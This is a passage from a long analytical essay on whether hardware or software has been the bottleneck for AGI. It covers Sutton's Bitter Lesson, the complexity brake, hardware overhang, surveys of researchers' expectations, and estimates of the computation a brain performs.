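Moravec's reason has held up best. Richard Sutton, who formalised temporal-difference learning, later turned a similar observation into a general rule in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. He thought researchers kept choosing the wrong approach because they worked as if computing power would stay the same. Built-in knowledge always helps at first, but it makes a program harder to scale up when far more computation becomes available, which takes only slightly longer than a typical research project.

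His first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with a program that combined search with learning from games against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entries that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

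Sutton thought that search and learning were the two methods that could use almost any amount of computation. He wanted researchers to build in only these "meta-methods" and let the machine discover everything else. The brain-inspired programme is compatible with this advice, since a learning rule copied from the cortex would be a meta-method too. His advice also resembles Clune's plan for the self-improving route, which would replace hand-designed learning systems with learned ones.

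The bitter lesson is a weaker claim than the hardware argument. Sutton did not say that anyone with enough chips would find the right method, and in each of his examples somebody had to invent a way to use the extra computation. Even the vision networks he praised contain convolution, an assumption about images that people built in. His list also includes only successes, so it does not show how many general methods used a lot of computation and failed.

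Large language models are the best evidence for his view. Developers have made them much more capable by adding compute, parameters and text. Solomonoff had expected machines to read almost any English text only after someone found a general theory of problem solving. Language models learned to do so without such a theory, and models of the same general kind now write software and prove theorems.

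Sutton himself doubts that language models are a clean example. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### Proofs from general-purpose models

Research mathematics is a demanding test, because many people thought it would require new principles of reasoning. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Alpöge had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent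 checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude moved well ahead near the end. The first version of the proof was far longer than necessary. One posted five days later had 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth as many. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. Because Lean definitively checks each step, a failed attempt uses machine time but does not have to waste an expert's time.

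OpenAI relied less on guidance and more on trying many problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People chose the problems, but for most of them nobody steered the model towards a proof. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reports that the manuscripts, posted in October, contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven of the problems, a success rate that a company can accept if it can afford thousands of attempts.

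These results are a striking success for general methods, but an older proof shows why they do not settle the argument in favour of hardware. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for 60 years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. An H800 chip at its peak rate performs that many arithmetic operations in less than a fifth of a second. If only hardware had been missing, researchers could have proved more famous theorems by running EQP on bigger computers. The 2026 proofs came from a different kind of program, trained on a vast amount of text.

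### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a well-known case for the other side, aimed mainly at Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that nobody can write the software for human-level AI without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that this understanding does not advance exponentially. They attributed this to what they called the complexity brake. As scientists understand a natural system better, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Insights come unpredictably, and a new one may force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled.

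AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an outline by a group that studies AI forecasting, says researchers could get the software by understanding the brain, duplicating it from scans, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison for scanning: a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together.

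Their scepticism looks justified so far for brain emulation. The worm's wiring diagram did not lead to a full simulation, and as researchers learned more about the worm, they found more details that a model may need to include.

The brake is a weaker objection to AI built from scratch. Language models were developed without a science of cognition. A year after Allen and Greaves wrote in October 2011, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network that won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning then grew rapidly. The network required faster chips, more data and good engineering, but no new theory of how people see.

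In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He and Moravec have also appealed to the small size of the genome, which limits how long a description of the brain's design can be. This limit does not show that the design is easy to work out, since even a short program can be very hard to understand.

AI Impacts made the more basic criticism that Allen and Greaves called progress slow and the goal distant without measuring either, so their argument can't show that researchers will miss a particular date. The hardware argument's two-decade timeline has the same weakness.

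### Faster chips, slower programs

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) made a different complaint, based on the software people used every day. He accepted Moore's law, which he took to mean that the computation available for a given price doubles about every year and a half. But he thought programs were becoming slower and more bloated as chips got faster.

Lanier gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour, but on a laptop that was much faster in every respect, it had to run overnight. One reason was that there were more files, and the time many algorithms need grows faster than the amount of data. If a task takes time proportional to the square of its size, a computer that is 1,000 times faster will need 1,000 times longer to process 1,000 times as much data. Disk capacity had also grown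 faster than the speed of the connections to disks, so those connections slowed the whole process. Lanier added that large programs accumulate old code whose parts fit together badly, and that a small error can stop the whole program.

Much of this is still true of ordinary software, but it is poor evidence about AI. Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. Programs in these areas learn from data, and such programs turned out to be the part of software that mattered most for AGI. He said that conventional software "breaks before it bends" in a world that favours statistics, but neural networks are statistical and usually still work when their inputs are slightly unfamiliar.

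His point about scale applies better. In the earlier scaling-law example, halving the part of a model's error that training can remove may take about a million times the compute, so computing power can grow exponentially for years and still reduce error only modestly.

Lanier also anticipated a problem for the self-improving route. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network that grows until it can rewrite its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known example, the layer of a system that changes quickly can't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this description because it quickly rewrote the tools around a language model but did not change the model. Systems that adjust a model's weights or search for new learning rules change a deeper layer, so the limit may not be permanent.

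### Back to the age of research

Sutskever, who helped make scaling popular, has given the most prominent recent version of the software argument. He was on the team behind the 2012 network, co-founded OpenAI, and later left to start Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies had a recipe that reliably turned more compute and data into better models. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, so he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

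One of his reasons was that the supply of training text is finite. Another was that models generalise much worse than people, even when they do well on tests. He compared a model to a student who spends 10,000 hours practising for programming competitions and becomes excellent at them. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and is likely to have the better career. Companies train models like the first student, but with even more practice.

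Sutskever also argued that important ideas had not needed the largest computers of their day. His 2012 network ran on two graphics chips, and the 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer used no more than 64. Both examples can also support the hardware argument. Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, and their success in 2012 came largely from faster chips and more data. Sutskever has a stake in this debate, because his company has much less money for computers than its main rivals.

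The mathematics results of 2026 count against a strong reading of Sutskever's comparison, because a student who had only memorised drills would be unlikely to make progress on hundreds of research problems. But proofs are easy to check, which makes mathematics a good subject for intensive practice, so success there does not show that models now generalise as well as people do in other subjects. The companies also have not published enough to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of new methods. If the new methods mattered most, Sutskever was right that progress depended on research, though that progress came sooner than many sceptics expected.

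### When hardware gets ahead

Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if software were the bottleneck. They thought this would affect both when human-level AI arrives and how suddenly people feel its effects.

Sandberg reported that in many fields the link between better hardware and better AI was real but fairly weak. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as dramatically. He suspected that AI depended on rare inventions that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 people could do in ten, because each experiment takes time and the next step depends on its result.

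If hardware is the limit, researchers already have the right software, or something close to it, and are waiting for a computer big enough to run it. They will build the first AGI as soon as they can barely afford the hardware, so little computing power will be left for more copies. Its influence will grow only as fast as people can make more hardware.

If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing idea. By the time they find it, computers are far more powerful than one AGI requires, an excess Sandberg called a "hardware overhang". The developers can immediately run many copies of it, or run a few copies faster, and an intelligence explosion could be very rapid.

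The difference can be large. Suppose the world has one million suitable machines, each costing $2 an hour to run, and one company controls 5% of them.

| | Hardware was the limit | Software was the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Machines needed per copy | 10,000 | 10 |
| Cost of running one copy | $20,000 an hour | $20 an hour |
| Copies on the company's machines | 5 | 5,000 |
| Copies on all machines | 100 | 100,000 |

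At $20,000 an hour, hardly anyone would use the system in place of a person, and it would be worth running only on a few exceptionally valuable problems. At $20 an hour, it would be cheaper than many professionals from the first day, and one company could run 5,000 copies without buying any chips.

The system that needs more machines per copy could also spread, but over years. Running 100,000 copies would take a billion machines, a thousand times the original stock. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported for the world's compute capacity, this would take a little over seven years. If better software also cut the machines needed per copy by two-thirds each year, it would take about three and a half. Even this gradual spread could therefore be quick by historical standards.

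The spare machines could instead be combined into one large machine. Solomonoff suspected that this would achieve more than many small machines with the same total power, because human researchers exchange ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, while all the parts of one machine could share everything. How far this holds for a real AGI would depend on how well its work can be divided among chips.

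Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. A change that was both late and gradual seemed to him hard to argue for coherently. He considered a sudden change more dangerous because societies would have little time to prepare and developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

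One remedy he considered was to speed up whole brain emulation, hoping it would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But this would work only if the scanning and neuroscience were finished before the hardware was ready. If researchers had plenty of computing power but still lacked some fact about synapses, the first working emulation would come with the same overhang.

Change could come late and still be smooth. The argument for a sudden jump assumes that the missing software arrives more or less all at once. If it comes in many pieces, each making AI systems somewhat more useful, companies will use the available hardware as the pieces arrive. Most of the million machines would then already be running systems nearly as good as the final one, so the last improvement would change much less.

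### Training leaves machines to spare

The way developers build AI today complicates the hardware-limited case. Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning works best for a program that needs a lot of computing power to run. A language model needs it mainly for training, and once training ends, the same machines can run copies of the model.

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes three times as much computation per token as running it. The computation used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore generate 30 trillion, whatever the model's size. In the earlier example, training took 1,000 chips four weeks. If those chips ran the model as efficiently as they trained it, they could generate 30 trillion tokens in another four weeks. At two tokens per word, a person speaking 200 words a minute without a break would produce about 16 million tokens in that time, so the chips would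 produce as much as nearly two million such people.

Real systems would manage less, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, and a hard problem can require a lot of written reasoning before the answer. Still, a company that could only just afford to train the first AGI could probably run many copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar prediction about AI that can do AI research. Soon after such AI exists, it predicts, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

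The exception would be an AGI that needed enormous computation for every task. If each useful answer took weeks on a large cluster, the first system would again be scarce and expensive, as in the left-hand column of the table. The size of the overhang therefore depends on how much computation the finished system uses for an hour's work, which the cost of training does not predict well.

### Telling the two cases apart

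Researchers can test directly whether hardware or software is the bottleneck by running an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one, and comparing the results. If old methods improve steadily as the hardware grows, hardware is probably the tighter limit. If they level off and a new method does much better on the same machines, the tighter limit is probably software. The test works only for abilities that some program already has, so it can't rule out that AGI needs an idea no existing system contains.

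The price of the first system to do a given job is another clue. If only a giant company can afford the system at first, and it gets cheaper as chips improve, hardware was probably the bottleneck. If it runs on ordinary equipment from the start, that suggests the hardware had been ready for some time. It would also help to know who built the system, because a small group with few chips could get there first if the bottleneck was ideas, but probably not if it was compute.

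The strongest models currently come from companies with very large computing budgets, as proponents of the hardware argument would expect. But those companies also employ many of the best-paid researchers and can run more experiments, so their lead does not show whether hardware or software matters more. High demand for chips shows that hardware limits how many people can use today's models, but the software for AGI may still be missing. A hardware overhang can exist even when no machines are idle, because owners can switch busy ones to more valuable work.

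The bottleneck can also shift between hardware and software over time, so different judgements about it could each be right for their own period. Moravec describes AI before 1990 as short of computing power because researchers couldn't afford the much faster computers that existed elsewhere. The deep learning results of 2012 came from an old idea once chips and data were sufficient to make it work. Sutskever thought that by 2025 the main constraint had shifted back towards ideas.

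The bottleneck could also be something other than hardware or software. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses Sandberg's list of possible limits, which includes investment, the speed of communication between parts of a machine, and the time needed to gather information from experiments.

The invention of AGI could itself shift the bottleneck from researchers to hardware. In the software-limited example, all 100,000 copies might work on improving AI, which would relieve the shortage of researchers. But those copies would occupy all of the million machines and leave none for testing their ideas. If the owners set aside half the machines for experiments, they could run 50,000 copies, each with ten machines to experiment on. A copy that needed 10,000 machines for a test would have to wait for 999 others to give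 up their shares.

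## Which route researchers expected to succeed

Since 2006, several groups have polled AI researchers on how AGI will arrive and what drives progress towards it. These polls record what well-informed people believed before today's systems existed, so we can compare early expectations with what companies later built, though the polls can't show which route will work.

### An even split, and a vote for combining everything

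On 16 January 2011, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute handed out a questionnaire at a conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that 32 people answered a question about how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Eight chose "extremely close to biology", which the form explained as whole brain emulation, twelve chose "substantially inspired by biology", and twelve chose "completely artificial", meaning as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. Sandberg and Bostrom could not distinguish this from an even split. If 32 people chose among the three options at random, their answers would be at least this uneven about 60% of the time.

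Only 35 people returned the form, a response rate of about 41%, and some had come in groups that probably shared a view. Sandberg wrote in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular". Still, most respondents had already taken a serious interest in the subject, so their guesses were informed. Philosophers and computer scientists did not differ significantly on this question either, though with so few responses only a large difference would have been significant.

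Respondents were also asked on the form for a milestone that would make people expect human-level AI within five years. Some named an emulated monkey or dog. One named agreement that scientists understood the brain's core algorithms, and another named an AI as good as a human AI researcher.

Two years earlier, 21 people at the AGI-09 conference had agreed much more. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, offered them seven techniques, including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. The eighth option was an "integrative" design combining several of these. A strong majority preferred the integrative design, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Probability theory did best among the single techniques, but none had more than a few strong supporters.

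The two results don't really conflict. Respondents in Oxford had to say how brain-like the first AGI would be, and a design that combines neural networks with logic could fit either of the last two categories. People who favour quite different approaches can also agree on "integrative".

### Seventeen approaches

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger poll from 2012 and 2013. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick any number of options and ticked between four and five on average.

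| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join memory, planning and other modules) | 42.0% |
| Brain algorithms found by computational neuroscientists | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| AI with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Brain emulation | 29.0% |
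| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Unlisted methods that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Logic-based AI | 21.3% |
| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| None, because no method will ever help | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence (many simple agents acting together) | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets (diagrams of linked probabilities) | 2.6% |

Studying minds and brains ranked high, and hardware came fifth. But with 170 responses, chance could easily move any of these figures by several points, so the order from second to seventh place means little.

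Support for brain emulation was 29% overall but differed sharply between the four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed. Replies came from 43 of 88 people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 72 of 111 at two AGI conferences, 26 of about 250 members of the Greek AI association, and 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Emulation got 0% among the most-cited researchers and 46% among the AGI conference-goers, who supplied about two-thirds of all the votes for it. The AGI conference-goers had met in Oxford at events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap. If more of the sample had come from mainstream AI, emulation would have ranked much lower.

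Müller and Bostrom gave little weight to the list. They called it an eclectic mix and included the question partly to make people think about what AGI involves before asking when they expected it. Some respondents disliked the categories. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one complained that there was a box for neural networks but none for machine learning in general. Another thought AGI could come from reverse engineering the brain or from invention, wasn't sure which would work, and wanted researchers to try both.

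People who thought the subject misguided may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to tell whether non-respondents held different views from respondents.

They also obtained unpublished results from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended. Of 89 people there, 25 thought scientists would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought within 25 years, or by 2031. Another 45 said it would take at least a century or never happen. Goertzel guessed that same year that the brain route would take until around 2040, which was therefore on the optimistic side.

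### Money, chips and ideas

At AGI-09, Goertzel and his colleagues had also asked how much sooner AGI would arrive if the field received $100 billion a year. People's estimates moved by only a few years, although some read $1 billion because of a typing error. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. Several expected the money to slow the work, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) add that people were especially sceptical of funding only a few approaches.

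This statement of the software bottleneck came from the people who would have gained most from denying it, which makes it more credible as an honest opinion, but it has turned out to be a poor forecast. By 2025 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and the energy to run it (Fortune, 2025), and they concentrated the money on one broad approach. They have not built AGI, but their models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

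AI Impacts asked about inputs more systematically. Its respondents, who had published at leading machine learning conferences, estimated how much less progress AI would have made if the past decade had gone differently. The table gives the median answers from its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Imagined change | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
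|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

Between 59 and 71 people answered each question in 2016. The 2022 survey had 738 responses (a 17% response rate), and each person saw only some of the questions.

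Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise in autumn 2023 as part of a survey of 2,778 researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Hardware again ranked highest, but algorithms had dropped to the bottom alongside researcher effort. Grace and colleagues thought the answers were still close enough to count against the common view that cheap computing drives most progress. Suspiciously many answers were 0% or 100%, which suggests that some respondents misunderstood the question.

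Each column adds up to more than 200%, so these figures are not shares of the credit. If progress were proportional to the number of times effective compute doubled, the separate reductions in progress from halving hardware growth and halving algorithmic growth would add up to about 50%, because doing both would halve the total. The 2022 medians for those two inputs add up to 110%. Respondents may have thought that each input makes the other more useful, as when faster chips let researchers test more ideas, or they may have answered each question intuitively. The wording could also have influenced them, since in 2016 the hardware question listed 75% as a possible answer, while the question about researchers listed 50%.

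The low figure for researcher effort is easier to interpret. Most respondents thought that half as many people would have achieved well over half as much, presumably because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same computers. Interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also suggest that progress rises less than proportionally with research labour. Forethought asked AI researchers to imagine an AI company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which would multiply its research labour by 900. Forethought concluded that a shortage of compute for experiments would probably still hold back progress, although the copies could design better experiments and learn more from small ones.

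In its surveys, AI Impacts asked about self-improvement only as something that might follow AGI. Respondents judged the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2022, 33% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 46% thought it unlikely and 21% gave it an even chance. The median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. These answers show that researchers took Good's feedback loop seriously, but not whether they expected such a loop to produce the first AGI.

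### Doubts about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. The Decoder reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had also doubted that scaling up language models would produce it.

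According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Most were therefore outside the companies that train the largest models, so they may have known less about what scaling was achieving but also had less stake in its success.

The answer is hard to assign to either route, because respondents could reject scaling whether they wanted a learning rule from the cortex or more logic. "Current approaches" also kept changing. Developers were already using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether a much larger version of that would count as scaling or as something new.

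AAAI did ask about one possible missing ingredient, symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered its questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Only a little over 55% of the sample answered these questions, and most of them did research related to reasoning. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives the majority view some support, because Lean, which checked the proof, is a symbolic system. But Lean only checked the proof, and Claude, a neural network, helped to find it.

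Later reports address related questions. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November study, rather than a poll, that found scaling was reaching its limits. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result doesn't show how they expect AGI to come about.

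A survey for *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) offered a clearer choice of routes, but to consciousness rather than AGI. In early 2025, 67 experts were asked what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. Their median probabilities were 50% for machine learning, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for anything else, such as neuromorphic or quantum systems, and 20% for "never". Yet when the same experts judged what could be conscious in principle, they rated brain simulations highest, at 88%, and machine learning lowest, at 70%. They expected machine learning to be first because it already existed and attracted most of the investment, whereas the Human Brain Project and similar efforts had missed their goals. Some added that AI might speed up brain emulation later.

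Caviola and Saad probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds important. Even so, their result counts against emulation. The question favoured emulation, since respondents thought it was the system most likely to be conscious, yet they gave it only 15%. AGI requires intelligence but not consciousness, so emulation would presumably have done worse in a poll about AGI.

### What people expected and what they built

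Researchers have often been wrong about dates. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later. The wording of the questions also had a huge effect. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same. Answers to questions about routes, which offer vaguer options, may be just as sensitive to wording.

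The polls were somewhat better at predicting which ingredients would matter. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets came fourth, fifth and sixth on Müller and Bostrom's list, and developers combined those three to make language models. The three options ranked above them contributed much less directly. The timing partly explains this ranking, because the poll began soon after a neural network won the 2012 image recognition contest and five years before the transformer. Respondents were predicting what would lead to AGI, which nobody has built, so cognitive science may yet matter more than it has so far.

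The 2011 Oxford answers are harder to judge, because a language model fits two of the three categories. Its artificial neurons owe something to the brain, but its architecture owes very little. No leading system fits the third category, "extremely close to biology", which a quarter of the Oxford respondents chose. Supporters of integrative designs at AGI-09 could count AlphaEvolve as one, because it combines a language model with evolutionary search.

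## How much computation a brain performs, and what follows from it

The hardware argument depends on how much computation a brain performs. Researchers estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to do the same cognitive work. They cannot measure the figure directly in a brain, because neurons do not perform floating-point operations.

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving), compared four ways of estimating this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts. He was looking for an amount of computation that would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Similarly, someone planning a brick bridge can count the bricks in an old one to learn how many are enough, but a better design might need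 fewer.

### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method treats the arrival of a spike at a synapse as a small calculation:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The low values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s. The high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times as much.

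His firing rates are lower than those in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second. Recordings tend to favour active neurons, which raises the measured average. Spikes also use so much energy that, by Peter Lennie's 2003 calculation, an average of 1.8 per second per neuron would take more than the whole brain normally consumes.

One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike simply adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. But the effect actually rises and fades over milliseconds, and one published estimate allows 40 FLOP for that. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this and leaves some room for other complications.

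The table starts from one plausible set of values and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ synapses, 1 spike per second, 1 FLOP per spike | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 spikes per second | 10¹⁴ |
| 100 spikes per second | 10¹⁷ |
| 100 FLOP per spike | 10¹⁷ |
| One FLOP at every synapse every millisecond, spike or no spike | 10¹⁸ |
| A large artificial network for each of 10¹¹ neurons | 2 × 10²¹ |

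Assuming that every synapse updates each millisecond multiplies the estimate of the brain's computation by 1,000, as does raising the assumed firing rate from 0.1 to 100 Hz.

The last row uses a 2020 result by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The imitation required a network with seven layers, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith gave the result limited weight, partly because Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might also work. The team also tried to predict individual spikes with high precision, which a brain may not need.

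Determining when each neuron fires also takes computation. A very simple model of this takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and one that tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane takes about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the totals are again 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. Several experts thought that learning would only about double the computation required, if the brain's method takes about as much computation as backpropagation.

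Counting parts can also give a figure that is much too high. Carlsmith tried the method on Nvidia's V100 chip, as if he didn't know how it worked. The chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times lower. Counting a brain's parts may overestimate its computation in the same way, for example if thousands of noisy neurons together represent a handful of quantities. Emulation can't take full advantage of such redundancy, which is one reason Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for it run as high as 10⁴³ FLOP/s at the finest level of detail.

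### Scaling up from the eye

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up. Moravec used the retina, which sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that each fibre reports ten edge or motion detections per second, and estimated from his experience with robot vision that each detection takes about 100 calculations. That makes 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as heavy, so he estimated 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

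Later work suggests that the retina does more computation than Moravec estimated. It also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Two research groups have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send. Carlsmith estimated that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The networks may use more computation than necessary, since neither group was trying to minimize it.

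The choice of scaling factor matters almost as much. A brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as a retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. The newer retina models imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, depending on the factor.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by comparing the visual cortex with programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people. One efficient program needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second. It is hard to decide what share of the visual cortex does the same job, and Carlsmith doubted that the question was meaningful. He compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. His guesses at the share led to totals between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

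### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a possible ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If one FLOP can stand in for whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s must be enough.

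That last assumption doesn't follow from physics, because in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing almost no information. But there is no sign that brains work this way. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Several experts therefore thought the true requirement was far below the ceiling.

The final method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. AI Impacts compared how fast supercomputers pass signals around a network with how fast they calculate, and found a ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link crossed per second. Spikes pass through the brain's synapses 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ times per second, so this ratio gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, instead compared the brain with a V100. He estimated that the chip moves data at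 least ten times as fast as a brain, which would suggest that the brain needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith put little weight on either.

Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He stressed that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. The four methods share some assumptions, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement among four independent measurements would be.

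### The price of a brain's worth of chips

The table again assumes H800 chips running at 25% of their peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast.

| Estimate for the brain, FLOP/s | Chips per brain | Cost per hour | Brains per 100,000-chip data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.04 | $0.08 | 2.5 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 4 | $8 | 25,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 400 | $800 | 250 |
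| 10²¹ | 4 million | $8 million | One-fortieth |

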